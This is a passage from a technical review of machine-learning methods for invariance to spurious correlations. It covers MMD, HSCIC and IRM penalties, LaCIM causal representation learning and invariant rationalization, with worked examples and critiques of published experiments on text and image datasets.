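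so it is far from satisfying the marginal pattern. More generally, if a classifier has a true-positive rate t and a false-positive rate u in both groups, the gap between its rates of positive predictions is (0.7 − 0.3)(t − u). This is zero only if t = u, in which case the predictions carry no information about the label. On these data, only a useless yes-or-no classifier can satisfy both patterns.

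A model trained with the marginal penalty can reduce the gap by discarding information until its predictions are nearly constant, or by shifting its predictions down when Z = 1 and up when Z = 0. Suppose we took the classifier above and reversed randomly chosen positive predictions in the first group and negative ones in the second, until both groups had 50% positive predictions. Its accuracy would fall from 90% to about 75%, and its predictions would now depend on Z, which the penalty is meant to prevent.

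### Experiments with product reviews

Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties on BERT, a pretrained language model, which they fine-tuned with values of λ from 0 to 128. In the first experiment they created a nuisance attribute, Z, whose counterfactuals they could generate exactly. They took the first twenty tokens (words or pieces of words) of 100,000 Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, and labelled a review positive if it had four or five stars. They set Z for each review by coin flip and used it to choose the spelling of two common words. "The" became "thexxxxx" when Z = 1 and "theyyyyy" when Z = 0. (The other word is "a" in the main text and "and" in the appendix.) They then resampled the reviews so that the label matched Z only 30% of the time, which left 13,315 reviews for training.

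In these data, a model can predict the rating with 70% accuracy from the spelling alone. Swapping the two endings in a test review produces its exact counterfactual, so the researchers could count how often the predicted label flipped. The conditional penalty reduced the flip rate to 1.4% with little loss of accuracy. The best result for the marginal penalty was 2.8%. A strong marginal penalty also made predictions stable, but accuracy was very low. This fits the arithmetic above, because the data are anti-causal (the text expresses the rating) and a constant classifier never flips.

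This was a favourable test because a useful Z-free part was certain to exist. The other experiments used the tone of real reviews, measured by proxy from the star rating (one or two stars against four or five). In the causal-direction task, the model predicted whether a review received many helpful votes. In the anti-causal task, it predicted whether the product had the category tag "Clothing", which boots, for example, usually do not have.

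The researchers again made the label match Z 30% of the time. For the clothing task, they selected a subset of reviews. For the helpfulness task, they set different vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews. Z therefore directly affects the label, so the association is not confounding in the strict sense. The marginal pattern still applies because the label remains a collider between Z and the Z-free part of the text.

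They changed the tone of a review by replacing positive adjectives with random negative ones and vice versa, using fixed lists. On both tasks, models with a lower matching MMD changed their predicted probabilities less when the adjectives changed. On the clothing task, however, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to the edits than it was with no penalty. A likely reason is the second escape route described above, in which the model has to compensate for tone to equalise its predictions across tones. Editing the adjectives would then change the compensation even though the product is the same.

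Tone affects more than a review's adjectives, so stability under adjective swaps is weaker evidence of invariance than stability under the exact counterfactuals of the first experiment.

### Accuracy when the association changes

The same two tasks also tested accuracy under distribution shift. Models were trained on data with 30% agreement between label and tone, then tested at other levels of agreement. A classifier that uses only tone, and predicts the label that usually goes with it in training, is right 70% of the time at 30% agreement and 20% of the time at 80% agreement. The accuracy of the unpenalised models fell in a similar way, and on the helpfulness task it was worse than chance at 80% agreement. Models with a low value of the matching MMD lost much less accuracy on the shifted test sets. They were somewhat less accurate at 30% agreement because they no longer exploited the association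 between label and tone.

The final experiment used a naturally occurring correlation in MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Pairs whose second sentence contains a negation such as "not" are much more likely to be contradictions. Veitch and colleagues let Z record whether one of a few negation words was present, and measured accuracy separately for each combination of label and Z. The lowest of these accuracies, the *worst-group accuracy*, shows whether a model does badly on any one group, such as contradictions without a negation.

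MNLI is anti-causal because its annotators received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it. As the theory predicts, the conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy and only slightly reduced overall accuracy, while the marginal penalty did not improve on ordinary training. Even with the conditional penalty, the model gave every pair the same label at high values of λ, so its worst-group accuracy was zero.

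### Which shifts the theory covers

Veitch and colleagues also prove that invariance helps under a particular class of shifts. Two distributions are *causally compatible* if they have the same causal graph and the same proportions of each label, and differ only in the distribution of the confounder or in the rule that selects cases. For example, the distribution of the confounder changes when a shop starts selling more shoes and fewer books, and the selection rule changes when a classifier trained on films with at least 100 reviews is applied to all films.

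The theorem concerns the *best invariant predictor*, the one with the lowest expected loss among all counterfactually invariant predictors. For squared error or cross-entropy, the best invariant predictor on the training distribution is also the best one on any causally compatible distribution, provided that one of the following holds:

- the data are anti-causal;
- the data are causal-direction with selection but no confounding, and the association is purely spurious;
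- the data are causal-direction with confounding but no selection, the association is purely spurious, and the Z-free part and the confounder have additive effects on the label.

Under either loss, the best invariant predictor outputs the average label given the Z-free part, so it is enough to prove that this average does not change under a shift. In the anti-causal graph, knowing the label blocks every path from the confounder and the selection rule to the Z-free part, so a shift does not change the distribution of the Z-free part within each label. The proportions of the labels also stay the same, so by Bayes' rule the average label given the Z-free part does too.

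The conclusion is even stronger in this case. Every invariant predictor has the same expected loss before and after the shift, because the joint distribution of the label and the Z-free part does not change. Tan and colleagues state the result in this form for clinical notes from several sites. For example, the classifier with a 90% true positive rate and a 10% false positive rate remains 90% accurate whether 70% or 20% of one site's notes are positive.

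An example without additivity shows why the third case requires it. Half of all reviews in the example contain practical advice. Book buyers find exactly those reviews helpful, while shoe buyers find exactly the others helpful. Advice therefore goes with helpfulness 90% of the time in a shop where 90% of reviews are about books, but only 10% of the time in a shop where 10% are. In each shop, half of the reviews are helpful, and advice is unrelated to tone. Still, among invariant predictors that use only advice, the best one in the first shop is wrong 90% of the time in the second.

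Requiring label proportions to stay fixed also excludes many practical cases. If positive notes become rarer at every site, a classifier's loss will change even if no spurious correlation exists.

### When invariance is the safest choice

The theorem compares invariant predictors only with one another. A developer who knows only that the target data are causally compatible might prefer the *minimax* predictor, which has the lowest worst-case loss across compatible distributions. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant predictor is minimax if the previous theorem's conditions hold, the association is purely spurious, and the data have *overlap*. Overlap means that every value of Z that occurs does so with at least two different labels. The film dataset in which every horror film is excellent lacks overlap, since no selection from it can produce a bad horror film.

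Without these conditions, an invariant predictor can be needlessly poor. In an example from Veitch and colleagues, the text reveals only whether Y and Z are both 1. This could be a phrase like "laughed until I cried", if it appeared in all favourable reviews of comedies and nowhere else. Genre influences whether the phrase appears, so an invariant predictor must ignore the phrase, even though it implies a favourable review in every dataset. The table compares this example with a text that reveals only Z, assuming that both values of Y and of Z are equally common.

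| What the text reveals | Predicted probability that Y = 1 | Loss if Y and Z agree 70% of the time (bits) | Loss if they agree 30% of the time (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z only | always 0.5 (invariant) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Z only | 0.7 if Z = 1, 0.3 if Z = 0 | 0.88 | 1.37 |
| whether Y and Z are both 1 | always 0.5 (invariant) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| whether Y and Z are both 1 | 1 if they are, otherwise 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

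When the text reveals only Z, a predictor loses more under the reversed association than it gains under the original, so 0.5 is the safest output. For the phrase, the predictor that breaks invariance is better in both columns. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) gives a related construction for linear models with normally distributed noise. It starts with a predictor based on a set of variables whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. It then adds a quantity derived from another effect of the label, which is downstream of a variable whose mechanism changes between environments. This quantity depends only on the label and noise, so it is reliable in every environment, and including it lowers the worst-case loss.

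Real text probably contains many such cases, because praise takes different forms in different genres. A developer who expects only moderate shifts therefore has reason to prefer a smaller λ, or to reconsider whether genre should count as a nuisance.

### Unlabelled, continuous and numerous attributes

All of these penalties require someone to name the nuisance attribute and record it. This is easy for the hospital that a note came from but harder for a review's tone, for which the star rating is an imperfect substitute. A penalty on the rating still lets the model use differences in tone between reviews with the same rating. Tan and colleagues point out that if Z is entirely hidden and has no proxy, one cannot even detect from the data that the relation between Z and the label has shifted.

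The original penalties also assume that Z has two values. Quinzan and colleagues replace MMD with the *Hilbert-Schmidt conditional independence criterion* (HSCIC), which works with continuous attributes and with several attributes at once. For a given value of the conditioning variables, HSCIC uses kernels to measure how far the joint distribution of the prediction and the attributes is from what it would be if the prediction were independent of the attributes. With suitable kernels, this distance is zero for almost every value of the conditioning variables if and only if conditional independence holds.

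Their penalty remained effective in simulations with 10- and 50-dimensional attributes. It also worked on simple images where the nuisance was an object's horizontal position. It performed about equally well in the two text settings of Veitch and colleagues, although confounding in those settings violates an assumption behind its guarantee.

Quinzan and colleagues also propose a way to set the penalty's weight, which the data alone cannot determine. The developer trains a model without a penalty, decides how much accuracy to give up (5%, for example), and searches for the largest weight that stays within that limit. This makes the trade-off explicit but does not guarantee any particular degree of invariance.

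HSCIC takes a lot of computation and tuning. *DISCO* (2025), which proposes a penalty based on a conditional version of distance correlation, lists five hyperparameters for HSCIC but only two for conditional MMD, the penalty's weight and a kernel bandwidth. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) introduces CIRCE, a kernel criterion that takes less computation than HSCIC. Under certain conditions, CIRCE is also zero exactly when conditional independence holds.

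*Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (2022) settles for a weaker requirement. If A ⊥ B | D, then

E[A · (B − E[B | D])] = 0,

and the penalty is the size of this average in the data. It needs no kernel, but it can be zero when A and B are dependent. If A is the prediction, B a two-valued Z and D the label, equal average predictions in the two groups within each label are enough to make it zero. The classifier that assigns 0.5 to one group and a mixture of 0.1 and 0.9 to the other would pass if this happened within both labels.

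These methods also apply to models other than classifiers. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the same definition of invariance to reward models for language models, with response length as one choice of Z.

### Choosing the condition from the data

The analyst must also know the causal graph, since the wrong penalty can do harm. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2026) try to infer the right condition from data collected in several environments. Their environment label E takes the place of Z above but means something different. As Veitch and colleagues note, a developer may want predictions invariant to a review's tone without wanting them to be invariant to the website it came from.

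For a learned representation φ(X) of the input, the method considers three candidate conditions: φ(X) ⊥ E | Y, Y ⊥ E | φ(X), and φ(X) ⊥ E. It measures the violation V of each with a kernel criterion and weights each in proportion to exp(−βV). Training starts with a small β, so all three conditions contribute to the penalty, and gradually raises it so that the penalty concentrates on the condition the model can satisfy most easily. The idea is that a model can satisfy the right condition and still predict well, but would have to discard useful information to satisfy the wrong one.

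The method identified the correct structure in at least 89% of runs with 2,000 simulated examples and at least 95% with 5,000. The results are less convincing on Colored MNIST, a standard test in which the task is to tell images of the digits 0–4 from images of 5–9. Colour matches the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test data.

| Method | Condition it targets | Test accuracy |
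|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 27.2% |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | Y ⊥ E given φ(X) | 21.3% |
| CIRCE | φ(X) ⊥ E given Y | 10.3% |
| Behnam and Wang | chosen during training | 45.2% |

The new method selected the condition φ(X) ⊥ E | Y, which Behnam and Wang consider correct, in 92% of runs. CIRCE targets this condition too, but its accuracy was 10.3%, about what a classifier using only colour would get. How the penalty was estimated and optimised therefore evidently mattered a great deal. Even the best accuracy is below the 50% that random guessing would achieve. Behnam and Wang also chose the penalty's weight by accuracy on the test environment, which a developer would not have at that stage.

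On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, statistical tests rejected all three candidate conditions for every choice of training environments. The method still averaged 64.3% accuracy, compared with 62.2% for ordinary training. The conditions may therefore be useful approximations, but selecting one does not prove the causal structure.

### A broader comparison on text

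Tan and colleagues compared eighteen methods, including ordinary training, on three text datasets that each combine several sources. In training, positive labels were about four times as common in one source as in the other, and the test data reversed this. They tried 16 random hyperparameter settings for each method and ran the best one with five random seeds. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the reversed data for four of the methods. Downsampling discards training examples until the label and the source are independent. The conditional adversarial method trains a second network to predict the source from the main model's representation, taking the label into account, and trains the main model to make that prediction difficult.

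| Method | Drug abuse in clinical notes | Mortality from hospital notes | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| MMD penalty | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Conditional adversarial training | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Downsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

These gains from penalties are much smaller than the 2021 experiments suggested. The benchmark's MMD method comes from earlier work on generalising to new domains and is not the conditional penalty of Veitch and colleagues, so the comparison is not a direct replication. But the conditional adversarial method has a similar goal and did no better on average. Tan and colleagues also observed that representations of texts from different sources remained separated, and that penalties such as MMD did not easily remove the gap.

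Downsampling makes the label and Z independent in the training data, so Z alone no longer predicts the label and the model has less to gain from features that reveal Z. The conflict between the penalties also disappears, because the factor that was 0.7 − 0.3 in the earlier formula becomes zero.

However, *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) shows that balancing often fails to remove only the unwanted dependence from the causal graph, and that it can interfere with penalties applied at the same time. Balancing also discards much of the data when Z has many rare values, such as hundreds of uncommon illnesses, because the rarest value limits how much can be kept. If Z is continuous, the analyst would first have to divide it into ranges. Penalties such as HSCIC are most attractive when Z is continuous or has many rare values,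 but the benchmark tested neither case.

### When relations differ between environments

A more fundamental objection is that hidden confounding can make it better to learn different relations in different environments. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a simulated outcome that depends on an observed feature and a hidden confounder. The outcome rises with the feature within each environment, but the confounder's average changes across environments in a way that makes a regression on the pooled data find a negative slope. IRM made a similar mistake. Adding summary statistics for each environment, such as the feature's mean and spread, to the regression recovered the correct direction, and adding a proxy for the confounder improved predictions further.

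The two shops with opposite preferences for advice have the same problem. No single rule based on advice can average more than 50% accuracy across both shops, whereas a separate rule for each would be 90% accurate. In a third shop, words like "chapter" or "heel" could serve as a proxy because they reveal which product a review is about. The example doesn't contradict the theorem about causally compatible shifts, because the additivity condition excludes it. A predictor that takes the product into account also doesn't violate invariance to tone. The objection is to methods that require the same relation between features and label everywhere.

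Reddy and colleagues also offer a general argument. When a hidden confounder influences both features and label, and the features either all influence the label or are all influenced by it, they derive

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ(X); Y | E) − I(φ(X); Y | Ŷ),

where Ŷ is the prediction. The first term is the information that the features carry about the label within environments, and the second is information about the label that the features contain but the prediction misses. To maximise the left side, a model should therefore learn what is predictive within each environment.

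This derivation is less secure than the simulation. It relies on I(φ(X); E | Y) being at least I(φ(X); E) and I(Y; E | φ(X)) being at most I(Y; E), with both directions reversed when the label influences the features. By a standard identity, I(φ(X); E | Y) − I(φ(X); E) equals I(Y; E | φ(X)) − I(Y; E), so both inequalities can hold only if both differences are zero. Knowing the environment would then never change how informative the features are about the label on average, which is not true in general. The measurements raise a similar doubt. For a yes-or-no label, I(Y; E | X) cannot exceed 1 bit, but the published estimates are around 2 for seven of the eight datasets.

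The accuracy results do not depend on that derivation. Reddy and colleagues used tabular data, such as records for predicting whether a household receives food stamps, and tested the models on environments not seen in training. They compared models trained on features that clearly influence the label with models trained on two larger sets of features. XGBoost, which uses decision trees, and the standard neural network were trained in the ordinary way. Group DRO minimises the loss in the training environment where it is highest, and VREx penalises differences in loss between environments.

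| Method | Clearly causal features | Also arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Standard neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Ordinary training did best with every set of features. The gap may partly reflect tuning, because these figures average over five random hyperparameter choices, which disadvantages methods that are sensitive to their penalty weight. Most of the benefit of extra features came from the arguably causal ones, which added 2 to 7 percentage points. Adding the remaining features changed accuracy by −1.2 to +1.9 points, so the results are better evidence against choosing causal features too strictly than for including clearly non-causal ones.

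## Recovering causal factors from several environments

An independence penalty needs a record of the nuisance attribute for every training example. This is often impractical for photographs, since the background, lighting and camera angle may all correlate with the label. *Recovering Latent Causal Factor for Generalization to Distributional Shifts* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2021) instead uses several *environments*, which are data sources with different spurious correlations but the same causal mechanisms. Its Latent Causal Invariant Model (LaCIM) explains each image by unobserved *latent factors* and predicts the label only from the factors that cause it. An earlier version of the paper, *Latent Causal Invariant Model* (2020), describes the experiments in more detail and includes one more test.

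### Two groups of latent factors

Sun and colleagues use the example of telling cats from dogs in photographs taken on grass or on snow. Let S stand for the factors that cause the label, such as the animal's shape, and V for the remaining factors, such as the background. Both groups generate the image X, but only S generates the label Y:

V ← U → S → Y, with S → X ← V.

U is a hidden confounder, such as the time and weather when a photographer goes out. If the photographer meets dogs on grass on sunny mornings and cats in snow on winter evenings, animal and background will be correlated in the photos. Another photographer has different habits, so the correlation differs between their photos.

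The distributions p(x | s, v) and p(y | s) stay the same in every environment. The first describes how the factors produce an image, and the second describes how the causal factors produce a label. Sun and colleagues justify this by appeal to physics, since shape, colour and light combine into an image in the same way whoever holds the camera. Only p(s, v), the frequency of each combination of factors, changes. The 2020 version states the two invariants in terms of interventions, as p(x | do(s), do(v)) and p(y | do(s)). The 2021 version drops the do-notation, which makes no difference here because each interventional distribution equals the ordinary conditional distribution in this graph.

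The probability of a label given the image, p(y | x), can still change between environments. Suppose a photograph is so blurred that the shape fits a cat and a dog equally well, but the grass is visible. The best estimate of the chance that it shows a cat is 80% in an environment where 80% of the animals on grass are cats, and 20% in one where 20% are. An ordinary classifier trained in the first environment would still estimate 80% in the second.

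In this graph, S causes both the image and the label, so the graph is neither causal nor anti-causal in the sense used so far. Sun and colleagues have in mind cases like a clinician recording a patient's disease status while performing an ultrasound scan.

### When the data determine the factors

Nobody observes S and V, so different choices of factors might explain the data equally well. If S and V are single numbers, independent and normally distributed with variance 1, then so are (S + V)/√2 and (S − V)/√2. A model could fit the images equally well with these two mixtures as its factors, although both contain the background. In another environment where V has variance 4, the mixtures have a covariance of (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so a model with independent factors no longer fits them, but it still fits the original S and V.

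A model is *identifiable* if any two versions of it that reproduce the data exactly must agree on the quantities of interest. Sun and colleagues prove that LaCIM is identifiable in this sense under four main assumptions:

- The functions that generate the image and the label are smooth and invertible, so an image without noise would determine S and V, and a label without noise would determine S.
- Noise adds to the output of these functions, and its distribution meets a mild condition that normal noise satisfies.
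- Once U is known, the factors are independent, and each follows a distribution from the exponential family, a broad class that includes the normal and gamma distributions.
- U takes a limited number of values, and the environments differ enough in how often each value occurs and in how it affects the factors.

The guarantee holds *up to permutation*, so the learned factors may be in a different order from the true ones, and they may also differ by a constant. If the true causal factors are ear shape and muzzle length, the first learned factor might be muzzle length and the second ear shape, but neither will include information about grass. The order does not affect prediction because the learned p(y | s) uses the same order. Separation fails if one group of factors completely determines the other, as when every cat in every environment sits in snow.

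Classification violates the first assumption, since the label "cat" does not determine the animal's shape. A second theorem covers categorical labels and a wider range of distributions, but it shows only that, for a given model, some identifiable model produces arbitrarily similar data. This does not establish that the original model's factors can be recovered, because the same may be true of a model whose factors cannot be.

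The theorem also requires a minimum number of environments. In their slides on the paper, Sun and colleagues give this minimum as the larger of R and NK/(R − 1), where R is the number of values U can take, N is the number of factors in the larger group, and K is the number of parameters in each factor's distribution. Since R cannot exceed the number of environments m, NK can be at most m(m − 1). With two environments, that limit is two parameters, enough for a single normal factor with its mean and variance. Yet two of the experiments below use two training environments with 32 or 64 factors in each group. If these factors were normal, the theorem would require at least 9 and 12 environments, respectively. Good accuracy in those experiments is evidence that the method works in practice, but the theorem does not explain it.

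### Training

LaCIM is a form of *variational autoencoder*. An encoder network estimates a distribution over latent factors for each image, and a decoder network reconstructs the image from those factors. LaCIM has four parts.

| Part | Role | Same in every environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder p(x \| s, v) | produces the image from all factors | yes |
| Classifier p(y \| s) | produces the label from the causal factors | yes |
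| Prior pₑ(s, v) | gives the frequency of each combination of factors | no |
| Encoder qₑ(s, v \| x) | estimates the factors from an image | no |

For an image x with label y from environment e, the loss is

−log qₑ(y | x) − E[ w · log( p(x | s, v) pₑ(s, v) / qₑ(s, v | x) ) ], where w = p(y | s) / qₑ(y | x).

The expectation is over factors drawn from the encoder, and qₑ(y | x) is the average of p(y | s) over the same draws. The first term is the usual classification loss. The second rewards factors that reconstruct the image well and penalises an encoder whose distribution differs from the prior. The weight w comes from Bayes' rule and is larger for factors that give the true label a higher probability. If the encoder assigns equal probability to two values of s, and the classifier gives the true label a probability of 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other, the weights are 1.8 and 0.2.

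Training sums this loss over all environments. The decoder and classifier must work in every environment, so the priors and encoders have to account for the differences between environments.

In the model, U is meant to explain why S and V are correlated within each environment. According to the appendix to the 2020 version, however, the implementation uses separate networks to transform independent normal variables into S and V, which makes them independent within each environment. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) criticize the theory on similar grounds in *Identifying Latent Causal Content for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*. They argue that the identifiability result does not depend on U, so the model amounts to one with independent factors in each environment. This criticism fits the implementation better than the theorem, whose fourth assumption does mention U.

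### Predicting the label of a new image

None of the trained encoders suits an image from a new environment, because each one reflects the correlations of its own training environment. LaCIM instead searches for the factors that best explain the image, by maximising

log p(x | s, v) − λ₁‖s‖² − λ₂‖v‖².

The last two terms keep the factors from becoming too large. (Both versions of the paper print plus signs here, but that would reward large factors, contrary to the stated purpose.) The search starts from the best of several random candidates and improves it with gradient steps (50 in the Colored MNIST experiment). The classifier then picks the label with the highest p(y | s) and ignores v.

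The search still has to include v, because without it the search would distort s to account for the snow in the picture. This takes more computation than an ordinary classifier, which needs a single pass for each new image rather than an optimisation through the decoder.

### Simulation

Sun and colleagues first tested whether LaCIM recovers known factors. They simulated data with two causal factors and two others, and trained LaCIM on three or five environments, keeping the total number of examples the same. For comparison, they also trained it on pooled data without environment labels. They scored recovery by pairing each learned factor with a true one to maximise the correlations, then averaging those correlations.

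For the causal factors, the score was 0.71 with pooled data and 0.84 with three or five environments. For the other factors, it rose from 0.41 to 0.63 with three environments and 0.71 with five. The causal factors were probably easier to recover because the label provides information about them. The simulation supports using environment labels, but its data were generated to follow the assumed graph.

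### Photographs, digits and brain scans

The table shows accuracy in a new environment for three image tasks. The environments in the Alzheimer's task differ by patients' age in one version and by their level of tau, a protein associated with the disease, in the other. DANN and MMD-AAE train representations that look alike across environments. DIVA is an autoencoder with separate factors for the environment, the label and everything else. The undivided autoencoder is LaCIM without the split between S and V. IRM, introduced in the last section, is explained more fully below.

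| Method | Cats and dogs, 8 environments | Cats and dogs, 14 environments | Colored MNIST | Alzheimer's, by age | Alzheimer's, by tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60.3% | 59.3% | 91.9% | 62.1% | 64.3% |
| DANN | 58.9% | 60.1% | 84.8% | 61.0% | 65.2% |
| MMD-AAE | 60.8% | 64.8% | 92.5% | 60.3% | 65.2% |
| DIVA | 58.8% | 58.1% | 86.1% | 61.8% | 64.8% |
| IRM | 61.4% | 62.8% | 92.9% | 62.2% | 65.2% |
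| Undivided autoencoder | 60.4% | 64.3% | 93.6% | 62.7% | 66.6% |
| LaCIM | 63.2% | 66.4% | 96.6% | 63.8% | 67.3% |

LaCIM came first in every column, but some of these results are stronger evidence than others. The cat and dog photographs come from NICO, a dataset that sorts images by context. Cats made up 40 to 90% of the animals on grass in the training environments and 20% in the test environment. On snow, they made up 10 to 40% in training and 80% in the test. A classifier that labels every animal on grass a cat and every animal on snow a dog would be right 20% of the time in the test. All of the methods did better, so they used the animal to some extent. With 8 environments, LaCIM's lead over IRM was 1.8 points, less than the 3.8-point standard deviation of IRM's results across runs.

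Increasing the number of environments from 8 to 14 improved LaCIM by 3.2 points and the undivided autoencoder by 3.9. Sun and colleagues suggest that 14 environments worked better because they more easily meet the theorem's diversity condition, but this does not explain the autoencoder's gain, since the theorem does not apply to it.

The clearest result is on Colored MNIST, where colour matched the label for 95% and 99% of the digits in the two training environments and 10% in the test. This version is easier than the standard one described earlier, in which a random 25% of labels are wrong, so shape predicts the label less well than colour does in training. Sun and colleagues left this noise out because a randomly altered label is no longer a direct effect of the digit. Without it, shape predicts the label almost perfectly, and even ordinary training reached 91.9% accuracy. When they restored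 the noise and added another penalty to LaCIM, it performed about as well as IRM, with 67.6% against 67.2% for two environments and 69.5% against 69.4% for four.

The Alzheimer's task is to classify brain scans as showing the disease, mild cognitive impairment or neither. The test sets are small, with 63 patients in the split by age and 74 in the split by tau. Labelling every patient as mildly impaired would be correct about 55% of the time in either split. LaCIM beat the undivided autoencoder by 1.1 points in the split by age and 0.7 points in the split by tau, a difference of less than one patient in each.

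The extra test in the 2020 version comes closest to an intervention. Sun and colleagues pasted animals from some NICO photographs into the scenes of others, making 120 images in which the background doesn't help identify the animal. LaCIM classified 66 of them (55%) correctly, while the five other methods they tested each classified about 60 (49% to 50%) correctly. Random guessing would get at least 66 right about 16% of the time, so the difference is within sampling error. This test is not in the main text of the 2021 version.

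LaCIM did less well in an independent comparison. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested it on three versions of PACS, resampled so that the label proportions also differed between environments. LaCIM averaged 72 to 74%, well below the 84 to 85% of ordinary training. On TerraIncognita, a dataset of wildlife photographs from several locations, the two were level at 58.8% and 58.9%. Liu, Zhang and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may have tuned LaCIM less carefully than its developers would. Their method did better on both datasets, but it also trained on unlabelled images from the test environment. Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Generalization*, call that easier problem *domain adaptation*, and reserve *domain generalisation* for methods that see nothing of the new environment. Ordinary training used no test images, so this advantage does not explain why it beat LaCIM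 on PACS. One plausible reason is that LaCIM's decoder, unlike a classifier, has to reproduce paintings and photographs in detail before the search can find useful factors.

### Identifiability with fewer assumptions or fewer environments

Several environments are not always necessary. The companion model in *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses almost the same graph but trains on a single environment. According to the slides on LaCIM, the causal factors are still recoverable as a group, without non-causal factors mixed in, if the mechanisms are invertible and neither group of factors determines the other. However, the theorem no longer guarantees recovery of the individual factors or of the non-causal group. It also depends heavily on invertibility, which, as noted above, fails for categorical labels.

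Unlike LaCIM, most later work also aims to recover the causal graph among the latent factors. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) assumes that the observed data are a linear function of the factors. It allows the noise to follow any non-Gaussian distribution and to change freely between environments, as long as the environments differ enough.

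*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) drops the linearity assumption. It recovers both the factors and the directions of the arrows between them, provided that the mechanisms linking the factors change sufficiently across environments while the function that produces the data stays the same. This requires many environments. Work from 2024 needed at least 2n + k + 1 to recover an undirected graph with n factors and k links, or 36 for ten factors with 15 links, and recovering the directions of the arrows takes even more.

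*Beyond identifiability* (2026) shows that far fewer environments can be enough in linear models, even when nobody knows which factors each environment has altered. Its main condition is that for any two factors, some environment alters the first but not the second, and another does the reverse. Five environments can meet this condition for ten factors, because five environments form ten different pairs and each factor can be altered in its own pair. The method also needs one more environment in which no factor is altered. Natural data sources rarely follow such a design, so the result is most useful where researchers can intervene themselves, as in experiments on cells.

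Theorems of this kind also tend to assume that the environments cover the same range of factor values. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Catastrophic Interference*, point out that several earlier results require these ranges to overlap and to include the target data. In the Alzheimer's experiment, the average ages were 69 and 73 in the training environments and 82 in the test data, so the overlap may have been poor.

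### Invariant risk minimisation

LaCIM models how the whole image arises. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed in 2019, looks only for a representation φ(X) on which the same classifier is the best possible one in every environment. Finding it exactly is hard, so the practical version minimises

Σₑ [ Lₑ(φ) + λ · (dLₑ(w · φ)/dw at w = 1)² ].

Here φ(X) is the model's output in log-odds, Lₑ is the loss in environment e, and w is a number that scales the output. If making the predictions more or less confident would improve them in some environment, the derivative there is not zero and the penalty is positive.

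In the standard Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label with 90% accuracy in one training environment and 80% in the other, while shape predicts it with 75% accuracy in both. A classifier that uses only colour does best on the combined data by giving the matching label a probability of 0.85. This is too low for the first environment and too high for the second, so the derivatives of the loss with respect to a scale factor on the logit are −0.087 and 0.087. A classifier that uses only shape and assigns a probability of 0.75 has a derivative of zero in both environments.

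With natural logarithms, the two losses add up to 0.85 for colour and 1.12 for shape, and the unweighted penalty on colour is only 0.015. The shape classifier therefore has the lower penalised loss only if λ is above about 19. This sensitivity to λ may help explain why IRM did so much better in Sun and colleagues' experiment with noisy labels than in Behnam and Wang's. Sun and colleagues also point out that the theory behind IRM covers only linear models.

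### Environments in rationale selection

LaCIM's decoder produces a continuous output with added noise, which suits pixels better than words. For text, Chang and colleagues adapted the idea behind IRM to rationale selection in *Invariant Rationalization*, and called their method INVRAT. They require Y ⊥ E | M ⊙ X, meaning that once the rationale M ⊙ X is known, the environment E should add no information about the label Y.

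INVRAT trains two predictors alongside the selector. The first receives only the rationale as input, and the second also receives the environment the text came from. Let L₁ and L₂ be their respective losses. The selector and the first predictor minimise L₁ plus a penalty that grows with L₁ − L₂, while the second predictor minimises L₂. For ideal predictors, L₁ − L₂ equals I(Y; E | M ⊙ X), which is zero exactly when the required independence holds.

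INVRAT's penalty can break the tie in Chang and colleagues' graph of beer reviews, where several passages predict the smell score with 90% accuracy. Suppose the comment on smell is 90% accurate in both of two equally large environments, while the comment on palate is 95% accurate in one and 85% in the other. A predictor that doesn't know the environment has a loss of 0.47 bits with either comment. Knowing the environment lowers the loss to 0.45 bits for the palate comment but leaves it unchanged for the smell comment. MMI therefore scores the two comments equally, while INVRAT scores the smell comment higher. The difference is only 0.02 bits, so the penalty needs a large weight and accurate estimates of both losses.

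The beer reviews did not come with environments, so Chang and colleagues created them by grouping reviews according to how well the scores for other aspects predicted the target score. This uses the scores for the other aspects, which are nuisance attributes that a method based on environments is not supposed to need recorded.

### Correlations that do not vary

These methods can detect a spurious correlation only if its strength differs between the training environments. Suppose the digits in Colored MNIST also differed in stroke thickness, and thickness matched the label 85% of the time in both training environments. A classifier that uses thickness would then have no IRM penalty and a lower loss than one that uses shape, so IRM would choose it for any λ. INVRAT would likewise select a misleading phrase that is equally common in every environment. Two groups of reviews from one website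 share users, products and layout, so many spurious correlations will be about equally strong in both.

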